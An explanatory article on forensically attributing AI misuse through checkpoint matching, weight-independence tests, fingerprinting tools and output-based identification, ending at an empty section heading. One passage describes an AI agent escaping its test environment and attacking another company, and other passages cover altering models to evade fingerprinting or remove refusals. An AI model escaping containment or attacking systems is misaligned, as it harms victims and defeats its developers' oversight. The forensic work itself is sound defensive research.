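# Forensic attribution of AI model misuse using checkpoint registries and compute records

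## What investigators try to link, and to what

Forensic attribution of AI misuse is the attempt to trace a harmful act, or a suspicious copy of an AI model, to the model involved and then to the people responsible. Investigators may have only text from a disinformation campaign, traces of an attack on a server, an online service that runs on an undisclosed model, or a file of unknown origin. They compare this evidence with models they already know. Nobody has a complete collection of known models, so a comparison that finds no match is hard to interpret. Three kinds of record might make the collection more complete: public registries of models and developers, developers' reports of the computation used for training, and developers' inventories of saved model versions.

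### How one model becomes many

A language model is a network of simple processing units. Its weights are numbers that set how strongly those units act on one another, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm corrects the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with selected examples or with rewards for good answers. Anyone with the finished weights file and enough hardware can run the model.

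A model's weights change throughout training, and developers save them at intervals, partly so that a crash does not erase weeks of work. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a laboratory that publishes its intermediate results, saved one small model at least every 1,000 training steps and released 267 checkpoints of it, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026).

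Training also branches. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 built a later family of models. For the larger of the two model sizes, Ai2 ran the middle stage of training twice in parallel and then merged models, combining several sets of weights into one. In post-training it tried four learning rates (which set the size of each correction) side by side, then tested and merged the candidates. After the release, it continued its best run for another 21 days and published the result as a new version. Ai2 also built separate variants from the base models, one that writes out its reasoning, one that answers directly and one for research on training methods. It released all the intermediate checkpoints. A developer that publishes only its final weights, or none, presumably goes through much the same process, but outsiders never see its intermediate checkpoints.

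Other people then make derivatives of the published models by changing their weights through further training (fine-tuning), merging, pruning (removing parts) or quantization (storing weights at lower precision to save memory). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. One IBM base model had eighteen direct derivatives, of which five were fine-tuned and the rest quantized. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models made up 21% of Hugging Face downloads, models with continued pre-training 16% and quantized models 4%. About 7% of downloads were of models at least two derivations away from their origin.

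A model's name is a poor guide to its lineage, the chain of checkpoints from which its weights descend. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined 46 models that Nvidia publishes under its Nemotron brand. According to Nvidia's documentation, 27 started from the weights of Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and nine from Meta's Llama. Only ten used weights Nvidia had developed itself.

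Distillation makes a "student" model resemble a "teacher" model without descending from it. The student's maker trains it on the teacher's outputs and never needs the teacher's weights, so anyone who can query a closed model can use it as a teacher. A derivative therefore implies that someone had the original model's weights, while a distilled model implies only that someone had its outputs.

Chang and colleagues may have found a related effect. The Nemotron models with Nvidia's own weights behaved more like Qwen models than chance would predict. Qwen models made up 20.4% of their nearest neighbours in behaviour, against 14.9% of the catalogue. When the researchers compared weights instead, the excess disappeared (11.9% against 12.0%). Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training data, which would explain the pattern, but the groups were small and the two comparisons used different catalogues.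 The researchers, who work for two companies that have their own fingerprinting tools, leave the explanation open.

### The chain of links

Attributing misuse to a named person or organisation requires five links: from the evidence to a model family, from the family to a checkpoint, from the checkpoint to a copy (one stored or running instance of it), from the copy to the account or machine that ran it, and from that account or machine to the person or organisation.

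Evidence can point to a model family because related models resemble each other in phrasing or in how they go about a task, but different models can also produce the same texts. Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024), in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, treat a model M as the set L(M) of all texts it can produce. If two models can both produce every text in a sample S, so that S ⊆ L(M₁) ∩ L(M₂), the sample alone cannot distinguish between them. They prove that identification can fail even with two candidates and unlimited text. The proof assumes that the investigator learns which texts a model can produce but not how often it produces them. Two models that can both write a given sentence may write it at very different rates, and Cebrian and colleagues accept that such differences could show up over time in ordinary samples. Their result is a strong reason for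 caution when an investigator has only a handful of texts from an unknown source, but much less so when the investigator can put the same question to a running service many times.

Identifying a checkpoint within a family takes finer measurement than identifying the family, because checkpoints in the same family differ little. In *DistDNA*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a model 20 prompts, collected four answers to each and looked for the nearest of 115 known checkpoints. The nearest one was correct 81.3% of the time, and a trained classifier raised this to 89.9%. Every model tested was among the 115, an assumption that may not hold in a real investigation. They also measured how much an operator's settings change a model's answers. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, from 1.0 to 0.8 moved a checkpoint's answers 0.975 away from its earlier ones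 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is more than the average distance of 0.943 between different models in the same family. An investigator who does not know the settings can therefore mistake one checkpoint for two.

Even a perfect match to a checkpoint does not show which copy was used. A developer may run the same checkpoint on many servers, a cloud company may host it under contract, and a thief may have it as well. The model's files and answers are of little help in telling these copies apart, so investigators need evidence about places and times, such as storage records and the history of who could access a file. To link a copy to an account or machine, they need request logs, login credentials, payment details or network addresses, and whoever operates the computers decides whether to keep these. Linking the account or machine to the people responsible takes ordinary investigation. Accounts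 can be stolen, machines can be rented through intermediaries, and an employee may or may not have acted on orders. Cebrian and colleagues place final accountability with human beings and treat the source model as an intermediate step towards identifying them.

Establishing one link does not establish the next. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) note that a claim about a commercial service may concern a model family, one version, the service that answers or the routing of a single request, and that evidence at one of these levels does not prove the others. Chang and colleagues likewise separate the descent of the weights from the identity of the publisher and from control over a running system. Investigators also do not have to begin at the near end of the chain. A log entry can lead from an attacked server straight to an account, and the account's records may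 then identify the model without any text analysis.

### Four cases

The difficulty of establishing each link depends on how the user accessed the model. If a developer hosts the model on its own servers for customers with accounts, much of the chain is already known. Suppose a fraudster registers under a false name and has the model write phishing messages. The developer knows its own checkpoints and copies, and its logs may show which account sent the requests. Investigators must then find out who controls the account.

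When a model's weights are openly released, people can run it without an account that investigators could trace. A gang might download such a model, train it to stop refusing criminal requests and run it on its own computers. Investigators could perhaps identify the model family, or even the checkpoint, but anyone who had downloaded it could be responsible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall open weights and that misuse is harder to trace when the models are used outside monitored environments.

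Suppose instead that an intruder copies the weights of a closed model from a developer's server and sells access to it under a new name. A match between this service and the developer's checkpoint would be far stronger evidence, since few people outside the company should have the file. Investigators would still need to rule out distillation, which can produce similar answers, and any partner with permission to host the model. The match also would not show who took the file.

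In the remaining case, the developer's own unreleased model does the harm, with no customer or thief involved. An agent (a model that acts through software tools) might escape its test environment and attack another company, as in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI attributed to its own agents. The victim can collect traces of such an attack but probably won't find a match for an unreleased model in any public collection. The developer's records can link the checkpoint, the machine and the organisation almost immediately, if the developer checks them and is willing to disclose what it finds.

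### Class traits and individual traits

Forensic science has long distinguished class characteristics from individual ones. In the lexicon of forensic terms published by NIST, the US standards institute, NIST's *Characteristics(s), Class* defines class characteristics as attributes that can establish membership of a group but cannot single out one member. NIST's *Characteristics, Individual* covers attributes that are "variably acquired" and can single out one member. FIU's *Physical Characteristics*, a training text from Florida International University, gives the width of a screwdriver's tip as an example of a class trait. The width comes from the design, so every screwdriver of that model shares it. Class traits still have value as evidence, but according to FIU's *Firearm Examiner Training*, it usually takes a considerable combination of them to equal one individual trait in court.

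A family's habits are class traits in this sense. A favourite phrase, a typical way to refuse a request or a preference for running tests after editing code may point to a family. Several of these together are stronger evidence, provided that they do not all come from shared training data. The exact values of the weights are much more specific and can identify a single checkpoint. But whether a trait is individual depends on what the investigator wants to tell apart. Among copies of a checkpoint, the weights are a class trait, because every exact copy has them.

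Two copies that agree in every bit cannot be told apart by anything they contain. Any measurement of the files has the same input in both cases and so gives the same result. Tests that involve chance fare no better: under the same software, settings and hardware, both copies produce any given answer with the same probability. Forensic scientists express the strength of a finding as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival. For identical copies A and B this is

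P(finding | copy A) / P(finding | copy B) = 1,

and a thousand further tests would leave it at 1. A screwdriver picks up scratches with use, and those scratches are its individual traits. Running a model ordinarily leaves the weights file as it was.

Two running copies of the same model may behave differently because their operators gave them different instructions or chose different temperatures. These settings belong to the installation, and an operator can change them quickly. To tell the copies themselves apart, investigators need outside records, unless the developer gave each copy a distinguishing mark in advance.

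### The reference collection

In all of these comparisons, investigators test their evidence against a set of known models, called the reference collection. It may hold weights files or only the models' recorded answers, and it may cover whole model families or single checkpoints.

In closed-set identification, the method gives each model c in the collection a score s(c) for how well it fits the evidence, then names the model with the highest score, even when the true source is missing from the collection. Open-set identification also allows the answer "none of these". Wang and colleagues' method first picks the best candidate, then computes a second score q for whether the evidence belongs to the collection, and accepts the candidate only if q reaches a threshold θ. Otherwise the result is "unknown", which means only that no entry had enough support.

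The choice of threshold involves a trade-off between identifying known models and detecting unknown ones. *CAPTA* (2026), which presents a method for identifying the models behind AI agents, reports a test with 20 models in the collection and others left out. With a target false rejection rate of 1%, the method correctly identified 98.6% of the known models but detected only 79.7% of the unknown ones. With a target of 10%, it detected 94.5% of the unknown models but correctly identified 89.8% of the known ones.

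Real collections leave out many models. Cebrian and colleagues took a list of 359 language models and 112 datasets and counted the variants that people could make by fine-tuning each open model on at most one dataset. The count passed 30,000 by 2025 and doubled about every six months. Most of these variants may never have existed, but an investigator still has to consider them as possibilities.

The important measure for a given case is coverage, the probability that the true source is in the collection, given a stated hypothesis about who made it. A provider's own list of models should have coverage close to 1 if the hypothesis is that a customer misused one of its hosted models. A public collection may have coverage close to 0 if the hypothesis is that an unknown laboratory used a model it never released.

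## Matching a weights file to a developer's checkpoint

Investigators may obtain a suspect model's weights from a seized server, a public download or the memory of a running machine. They can then compare the weights with a developer's checkpoints instead of relying on the model's answers, which vary with the operator's settings. The comparison can show whether the suspect file is an exact copy of a checkpoint. If it is not, statistical tests can often show whether the two sets of weights have a common origin.

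### Exact copies

SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so investigators can treat a suspect file and a developer's checkpoint as identical if their hashes match. The developer needs to share only the hash, not the weights. If it had already deposited the hash with a third party, it can also prove that it had the checkpoint by the time of the deposit.

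Changing a single bit of a weights file produces a completely different hash, and comparing two hashes doesn't show how similar the files are. Converting the file to another format, splitting it into parts or editing its metadata changes the hash even if the weights stay the same. A mismatch therefore shows only that the file is not an exact copy of the developer's checkpoint file.

Hashing each layer's weights separately helps a little, since it can reveal unaltered layers. Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution, which defines when one model counts as derived from another, accepts hash matching, layer-by-layer comparison and reproducible derivation scripts as ways to verify a checkpoint. A derivation script repeats the suspected change. For example, if investigators think a file is a 4-bit version of a known checkpoint, they can quantize the checkpoint with the same software and settings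 and see whether they get the same file.

### Similar weights

Further training usually changes many weights by small amounts, so investigators need a measure of closeness. A common one is cosine similarity, which treats the weights of two models as long lists of numbers a and b:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. Identical lists score 1. Two lists of n independent random numbers centred on zero typically score within about 1/√n of zero, which is 0.001 for a million weights.

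In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared models from seven families in this way. Related models had an average similarity of 0.906 and unrelated ones 0.034. The second figure is low but well above 0.001, probably because trained weights are not purely random. To interpret a score, investigators need to know how much similarity the two models would show if they were unrelated.

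### A test of independence

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to calculate this. Before training, developers set a network's weights to random numbers. The test measures evidence against the null hypothesis that the two models began from separate random weights. This hypothesis is written θ₁ ⊥ θ₂, meaning that the first model's weights are statistically independent of the second's. Two models with separate starts count as independent even if their developers used the same training data or trained one model on the other's outputs.

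The test relies on the order of a network's hidden units being arbitrary. These are the processing units between a layer's input and its output. If someone swaps unit 7 with unit 12, along with all their connections, the network still computes the same results. The random starting weights and standard training methods treat every position alike, so training was just as likely to produce a reordered copy of a model as the original.

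A derivative normally keeps its parent's order, so its unit 7 still resembles the parent's unit 7. If the models are independent, unit 7 in one has no special connection with unit 7 in the other, and a different order would fit about as well. The test has four steps:

1. Measure the similarity between the developer's model and the suspect model.
2. Put the hidden units of the developer's model in a random order and measure the similarity again.
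3. Do this T times, with a new random order each time.
4. Count the reordered copies that are at least as similar to the suspect as the original was. If there are k of them, the p-value is p = (k + 1) / (T + 1).

Suppose investigators make 999 reorderings and none is as similar to the other model as the original order is. Then k, the number of reorderings at least as similar as the original, is 0, and p = 1/1000 = 0.001. If the models had separate starting weights, all 1,000 orders would be equally probable, and the original would rank first in only one test out of 1,000. If 49 reorderings had been at least as similar, p would have been 0.05. The probability that the models are independent also depends on the other evidence in the case, so the p-value alone doesn't give it.

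Only the model that investigators reorder has to meet the conditions about random starts and training methods. A developer can therefore reorder its own model, whose training it knows, without having to trust the suspect's maker. However, a small p-value requires many reorderings. Zhu and colleagues made 99, so their p-value could not fall below 0.01.

A faster version of the test pairs each hidden unit of one model with a similar unit of the other and checks whether the paired units have the same positions. For independent models the pairing is a random shuffle, so a standard formula gives the p-value without any reordering. The test then combines the p-values of all layers into one.

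Zhu and colleagues tried these tests on 21 public models with the same architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 had a common origin, and the tests separated all of them from the other 141. One of the 69 was Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model whose makers had continued Llama 2's training with 750 billion more tokens (pieces of words), more than a third of the original amount. For that pair, the faster test gave p < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of what the software could represent. Such a number overstates how certain an investigator can be, because a mislabelled file or a programming error is far more probable. Llama 2 and the first Llama, which Meta trained separately, gave p-values between 0.25 and 0.98.

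As a harder check for false alarms, they trained two new models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. Sixteen comparisons at four stages of training gave values from 0.027 to 0.93, about what chance would produce.

Both versions of the test require models with the same architecture and can miss a derivative that someone has deliberately restructured. Zhu and colleagues built another test for these cases. It aligns the units of the two models twice, using different sets of weights from the same layer, and checks whether the two alignments agree. The result is not an exact p-value, but for the 141 independent pairs it was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. For all the related pairs it was close to zero. The test can also locate inherited parts. Meta made its small Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, and the test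 identified which layers Meta had probably kept.

### What a low p-value leaves open

A low p-value is evidence of a shared history, but it does not show how the two models are related. The suspect may descend from the developer's checkpoint, the checkpoint may descend from the suspect, or both may descend from a third model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not distinguish these cases.

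The third possibility matters whenever a developer has built on open weights. According to Nvidia's documentation, most of the Nemotron models discussed earlier started from Qwen or Llama. A suspect file could match one of these Nemotron models because another company started from the same public release. Investigators would also have to compare the file with that release and look for changes that only Nvidia's further training could have introduced.

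Zhu and colleagues tested Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, against Meta's Llama 2-70B and again got p < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. They describe Miqu as derived from Llama 2. The p-value is equally consistent with Llama 2 being derived from Miqu, so their conclusion about direction depends on what people knew about the two models' histories.

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, try to distinguish a direct parent from a more distant relative. They have in mind a false claimant who obtains, say, a model's grandparent and presents it as the parent. Their method takes the difference between the weights of the supposed parent (θ_P) and child (θ_C) and adds it to the parent's initial random values (θ₀):

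θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C.

The result is an artificial third model that should contain what the child lost or changed in fine-tuning. If the claim is true, the parent's knowledge on a set of test inputs should equal what the child retains plus what the third model contains. Shang and colleagues present this as a necessary condition, so failing the test counts against a claim but passing it is not proof. The method needs the parent's initial values, which an outsider is unlikely to have unless the developer saved them.

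Searching a large collection raises the chance of a false match. If investigators compare a suspect with 150 unrelated models and treat any p-value of 0.001 or less as a match, they have about a 14% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰, if the comparisons are independent). They should require a much smaller p-value in a search than in a test of one named suspect.

### Three recent tools

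*Achieving Zen*, a paper by Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues for the NDSS security conference of February 2026, describes ZEN, a tool that analyses a copy of a running machine's memory. ZEN can work even if the stored model file is encrypted, because the machine has to decrypt the model to run it, but hardware that encrypts memory could still block the method. The tool recovers the model's layers, connections and weights, then looks for the program code that implements those layers. For a drone's vision system, it narrowed 59,054 functions to the 342 that belonged to the model. ZEN then compares the model's structure and code with a library of known base models and picks the one with the highest score.

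Oygenblik and colleagues tested ZEN on seven base models and 14 customised versions of them, including both image and language models, and it identified the correct base in all 21 cases. They tested no models from outside these seven families, so the correct base was always in the library and the results give no false-match rate.

ZEN also doesn't compare the values of the weights. It assigned Llama 3 to Llama 2, which the researchers count as correct, because the two have almost the same structure (a similarity of 0.99 out of 1) and share much of their code. Zhu and colleagues compared the weights of the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 and found no sign that the two came from the same starting weights (p = 0.571). Both findings can be right, because a developer can reuse a design and its code while training new weights from scratch. A ZEN match could help in a dispute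 over copied software. In a case of stolen weights, ZEN may be most useful for extracting the weights from a running machine so that investigators can test them by other means.

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, released in 2026, compares two models with each other, or one model with a database of about 150 base models from more than 45 families. It first compares the architecture descriptions in the models' files. If these are inconclusive, it calculates five measures from the weights, including the geometry of the model's word representations, the distribution of large and small weights across the layers, and the direct similarity of weight values. It combines these measures into a score between 0 and 1, with 0.70 as the threshold for a match.

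Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models and reports four errors. All four involved drastic changes, such as distillation into a much smaller network or a rebuilt vocabulary, so apparently the kit missed four derivatives and made no false matches. With only 56 unrelated pairs, the true false-match rate could still be as high as about 5%. Even at 1%, investigators comparing a suspect model with 150 unrelated models would get one or two false matches on average.

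According to Cisco, the kit's first stage classifies two models as related if their architecture specifications are identical. This is hard to reconcile with Cisco's own warning that a configuration file cannot show whether someone copied the weights, so investigators who use the kit should insist on comparing the weights. Because the database holds base models, a match points to a model family, and investigators would need the developer's own files to identify a checkpoint.

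*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) fingerprints a model using only its weights. In each of the model's first eight layers, it multiplies two matrices that help determine which earlier words the model attends to. It then calculates each product's singular values and eigenvalues, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches or shrinks its input in different directions. It keeps the 256 largest of each kind per layer, so a fingerprint consists of 4,096 numbers. The distance between two fingerprints is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers, and a distance below 24 counts as a match.

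The main test used two target models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama2-7B, with 15 derivatives of them and ten unrelated models for each target. The derivatives were all within a distance of 21 from their source, and the unrelated models were all beyond 34. A threshold of 24 gave no false matches, but Zhang and colleagues chose it partly because it falls in this gap. The result would be more convincing if they had fixed the threshold before testing new models. Distances among ten unrelated models were all above 40, which gives some further support.

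SELF may not distinguish between checkpoints within a family. Two derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B, the official Instruct version and an "abliterated" version (one altered to refuse fewer requests), both had a distance of 0.6330 from the base model. This is probably because the alteration did not affect the matrices that SELF examines. A developer that wants to know which of its checkpoints someone took would do better to compare all the weights in the file with those of each saved checkpoint.

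### Why unrelated models can look alike

Cisco notes that models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have the same basic building blocks. Two independently trained models can therefore have layers of the same kind and size, and even the same tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. StableLM and Pythia share a tokenizer, although neither has weights from the other, and Cisco leaves tokenizer similarity out of its score for this reason. Cisco's constitution also lists look-alikes that do not count as derivatives, including Open LLaMA, a reproduction trained from scratch with Llama 2's architecture, and Llama-2-13B, which does not descend from the smaller Llama-2-7B despite the similar name.

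The problem is worse for methods that compare activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes a text. Tang and colleagues compared the activations of seven unrelated models. Every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, above the 0.5 cutoff below which an earlier method treats models as unrelated. When they replaced the trained weights with random ones in the same architectures, the average score fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Shared architecture therefore explains part of the similarity. Training adds to it, probably because models that learn from similar data represent it in similar ways.

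Tang and colleagues then tested three published activation-based methods on 672 unrelated pairs. With a threshold of 0.5, the methods wrongly matched 100%, 97.9% and 71.4% of them. Two methods based on weights made no false matches but missed 8.3% and 6.1% of the related pairs. Tang and colleagues' own method, which tracks how strongly each layer changes the activations, made no errors on these pairs. The evidence is somewhat weaker than 672 independent pairs would provide, because all the models came from seven families.

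Even a comparison of weights can mislead if it includes numbers that start at conventional values. Many networks contain normalization layers, which keep activations within a suitable range. Developers usually set the scaling factors in these layers to 1 before training, and the factors may not move far. Two independent lists of such factors, each with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + 0.1²) = 0.99, although neither model inherited anything from the other. A dispute over a model from the Korean company Upstage involved this kind of similarity.

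Reordering protects against this error. If all the factors are close to 1, a reordered list will be about as similar as the original, so the p-value will not be low. It will be low only if particular units resemble each other more than the shared average explains.

One kind of look-alike can also produce a misleading result in the independence test. Computers generate "random" initial weights from a starting number called a seed. If two teams use the same seed, software and architecture, their models can begin with identical weights. The null hypothesis of separate random starts is then false, so a low p-value would be correct even though neither team copied anything from the other's trained model. Cisco's constitution treats such models as unrelated. Before they allege copying, investigators should check whether the developer used a common default seed.

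### How much change a match survives

Some ordinary modifications make a model harder to match to its source than others. In SELF's tests, quantized models were within a distance of 0.02 of their source, and most lightly fine-tuned models were about 1 away. Extensive further training on code moved a Qwen model to a distance of 21. Pruning Llama2-7B to 1.3 billion weights moved it to 23.25, just under the matching threshold of 24.

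A low score on a single measure is weak evidence that two models have separate origins, because a derivative that does not show up on one measure may be obvious on another. Zhang and colleagues cite a cosine similarity of 0.0098 between Llama 2 and Llemma, which is lower than the average that Tang and colleagues found for unrelated models. However, the independence test gave p < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ for the same pair.

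Someone who wants to hide a model's origin may alter it on purpose. Zhang and colleagues tried to defeat SELF by training a model further, and the model lost much of its ability to predict text before its fingerprint had moved past the threshold. Zhu and colleagues retrained individual layers from scratch and could still detect the relationship. These results are encouraging, but both groups were testing their own methods. Zhu and colleagues also point out that nobody can list every change that would leave a model's outputs intact.

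Accusers can also cheat when a method compares two models' internal responses to chosen inputs. Zhang and colleagues warn that a dishonest accuser could search for inputs that make unrelated models look alike. Methods that use only the weights prevent this, but the accuser's checkpoint must still be shown to be genuine and older than the suspect file.

### Distillation

A distilled student starts from its own random weights or from the weights of a third model. Very different sets of weights can produce similar outputs, so training on the teacher's outputs does not push the student toward the teacher's particular weights or the order of its hidden units.

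DeepSeek trained several Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its own R1 model. SELF placed three of these distilled models within a distance of 5 from the Qwen or Llama models they started from. A test of weights can thus identify the model that supplied a distilled model's starting weights, but it gives no evidence that R1 was the teacher.

Cisco's constitution counts every distilled model as a descendant of its teacher, while the independence test treats a student with its own random start as independent. An expert who reports that two models are "related" or "unrelated" should therefore say which definition applies. Zhu and colleagues found strong evidence of shared weights between GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, a smaller model distilled from it, presumably because DistilGPT2's makers started it from parts of GPT-2. If investigators suspect distillation from a random start, they will have to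 look at the model's outputs or the teacher's query logs.

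## Matching outputs to a model

Investigators often have no weights to examine. The operator of a suspect service can keep its files private, and a disinformation campaign may leave only its texts. If investigators can still query the suspect model, they can choose the prompts, repeat them and run the same ones on known models. If they have only finished text, they have to work out how probable that text is under each candidate model.

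### Questioning a running model

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a single answer reveals little about how it tends to respond. DistDNA, the method that Hu and colleagues tested on 115 checkpoints, therefore gives the suspect model 20 fixed prompts four times each. A separate program called an encoder converts each of the 80 answers into a list of 768 numbers, and answers with similar meanings get similar lists. DistDNA groups the four lists for each prompt and measures how far each group is from the stored groups for known checkpoints.

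For one prompt, the squared distance between the suspect q and a stored reference r is

d²(q, r) = k̄(q, q) + k̄(r, r) − 2k̄(q, r),

where k̄(q, r) is the average similarity between an answer from q and an answer from r, and the other two terms are the average similarities within each set. The similarity of two answers z and w is exp(−‖z − w‖² / 2σ²). It is 1 for identical answers and falls towards 0 as they grow apart, at a rate set by σ. DistDNA averages the squared distances over the 20 prompts and names the checkpoint with the nearest reference.

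Two models that give the same answers equally often have a true distance of zero. But with only four answers per prompt, chance differences add to the measured distance, so even two samples from the same checkpoint won't match perfectly. Hu and colleagues prove that the expected addition to the squared distance is inversely proportional to the number of answers per prompt. When the total number of answers was limited, repeating a few prompts also worked better than asking many different ones. In a test with 30 checkpoints and 80 answers from each suspect model, asking 5 prompts 16 times each identified the right checkpoint 99.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for asking 80 prompts once each.

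Comparing whole clouds can reveal differences that averages hide. A model that alternates between "yes" and "no" might have the same average position as one that alternates between "perhaps" and "it depends". In an artificial test of this, comparing averages was right 58.3% of the time, not much better than chance, while the full comparison was right 91.6% of the time. The gain was much smaller on the 115 real checkpoints, from 80.4% with averages to 81.3% with the full comparison. When Hu and colleagues tested new answers from the same checkpoints against the old references, averages did better (76.7% against 72.1%), apparently because the full comparison also picks up chance variation between batches of answers.

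Both the 81.3% accuracy and the 89.9% that a trained classifier reached come from 4,140 trials, in which each checkpoint answered under 36 combinations of settings. Random guessing would have been right less than 1% of the time, and an earlier method, LLMmap, reached 63.6%. The collection was difficult because it included 17 small Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI, that differ only in size or random seed. Accuracy fell to 41.0% in the 20% of trials where rival checkpoints were closest together.

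Most of the 115 models were small, with seven billion weights or fewer. Hu and colleagues also tested DistDNA on 86 commercial services from six model families, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, but not on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. It identified the right service 86.8% of the time. In both tests, the true source was always in the collection.

### Why a change of settings looks like a change of model

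A model gives each possible next token a score u and converts the scores into probabilities in proportion to exp(u/τ), where τ is the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At 0.8 the same scores give about 65%, 28% and 7%. Each choice of token affects everything the model writes afterwards, so these small shifts add up over a long answer. Fine-tuning can have much the same effect if it makes the model's most likely answers even more likely. From the answers alone, an investigator may not be able to tell a checkpoint running at a lower temperature from a fine-tuned relative.

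Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved a checkpoint's answers further than the average distance between members of the same family. At 0.7 the shift was 0.992 on the same scale, slightly more than the average of 0.988 between models from different families. That scale stops at 1, so most values crowd near the top. Hu and colleagues also used a measure with no upper limit. On this measure, the drop to 0.8 again exceeded the average distance within families (3.05 against 2.73), but the drop to 0.7 stayed below the average between families (3.72 against 4.00). A temperature change is therefore easier to mistake for a switch to another model in the same family than for a switch to a model from a different family.

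DistDNA addresses this by querying every known checkpoint under eight different settings and keeping all eight sets of answers. The suspect model then needs to resemble only one of them. In the 30-checkpoint test, a classifier trained on one set per checkpoint was right 82.2% of the time, and one trained on all eight was right 99.0%. This requires storing 640 answers for every checkpoint in the collection.

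Matching remains difficult under some settings. Many services use a cutoff called top-p to discard the least probable tokens before choosing one. In one 30-checkpoint test at temperature 1, DistDNA identified every model with a top-p of 0.8, but accuracy fell to 77.1% with no cutoff. Hidden instructions from the operator also cause outputs to vary. When Hu and colleagues switched from plain prompts to a chat format, they collected new reference answers in that format. They leave open how well references gathered under one set of conditions work under another.

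### Testing for a common origin

DistDNA identifies one checkpoint, but an investigator may want to know whether a service runs any descendant of a developer's model, including fine-tuned versions that nobody has on file. *STEMMA* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) addresses this question with multiple-choice tests. Fine-tuning and hidden instructions most easily change a model's wording, and differences in wording disappear when the model has to pick one of a few options.

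Stemma selects questions to suit the developer's model. It keeps a question only if the model gives the same wrong answer when the options are swapped, the model favors that answer by a clear margin, and few unrelated models make the same mistake. Independent models often agree on correct answers, so a shared error is better evidence of descent. Qwen-2.5-7B agreed with its own fine-tuned version on 32 of 40 random questions and 39 of 40 selected ones. It agreed with a separately trained Qwen3 model on 21 of the random questions and 10 of the selected ones.

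In a larger trial with 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of the unrelated ones. It detected 93.5% in a second trial that varied how operators deployed the models. The investigator needs the developer's model and its token scores to choose the questions, but needs only answers from the suspect model. Zhang, Safronov and Martin assume that the suspect model's operator does not recognise the test questions or tamper with the answers. Someone selling a stolen model would have a strong motive to do both, so the questions should stay secret.

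It is less clear that models that behave alike share weights. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gave 32 models 250 unfinished texts, mostly about facts, and recorded the 20 tokens each model rated most likely to come next. It measured the overlap between two models as the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 0.22 for pairs with no documented relationship and 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their parents. The highest average, 0.48, was for Pythia models that had the same training data but no weights in common.

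Each of the last two averages rests on only three pairs, but further comparisons support the finding about data. Models that other organisations trained on the Pile, the public text collection used to train Pythia, also resembled Pythia. After a correction for common tokens, their overlap was 0.35 to 0.43, compared with 0.15 for models with no known connection. One group of the Pile-trained models resembled Pythia despite having a different kind of architecture.

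Wu and colleagues also tried to identify the origin of five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, comparing each with 33 candidates. The model that had supplied the starting weights was always among the two closest candidates, but was the closest only once. In one case, the closest was another model distilled from R1, but from different starting weights. A distilled model's behaviour evidently reflects its teacher as well as the model that supplied its weights, which helps investigators detect distillation but can confuse a search for stolen weights. Most investigators could not run the full version of TokenPrint on a closed service, because it requires access to the model's internal state. A reduced version that uses only the five most probable output tokens separated model families about as well as the full version.

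Shared training data can also cause a formal test to give a false positive. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) give a suspect model and its supposed parent random prompts and count how often the two choose the same next token. They then check whether the suspect agrees with the supposed parent more often than with any of several unrelated control models (*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*). *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports a false positive from this test on two Pythia models. EleutherAI trained them in separate runs, one on its full text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. Neither had any of the other's weights, but the test gave a p-value of about 0.00001 for the hypothesis that they were independent.

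The weight comparison described in the previous section avoids this error because its baseline comes from reordering the developer's own model. In Nikolić and colleagues' test, the baseline depends on which control models the investigator chooses. If none of the controls had training data like the suspect's, similarity due to data will look like similarity due to descent. Investigators can reduce this risk by including controls that probably had similar data, such as other models from the same developer. Even then, a match in behaviour is better treated as a reason to seek the weights or training records than as proof that someone copied a model.

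### When only the text exists

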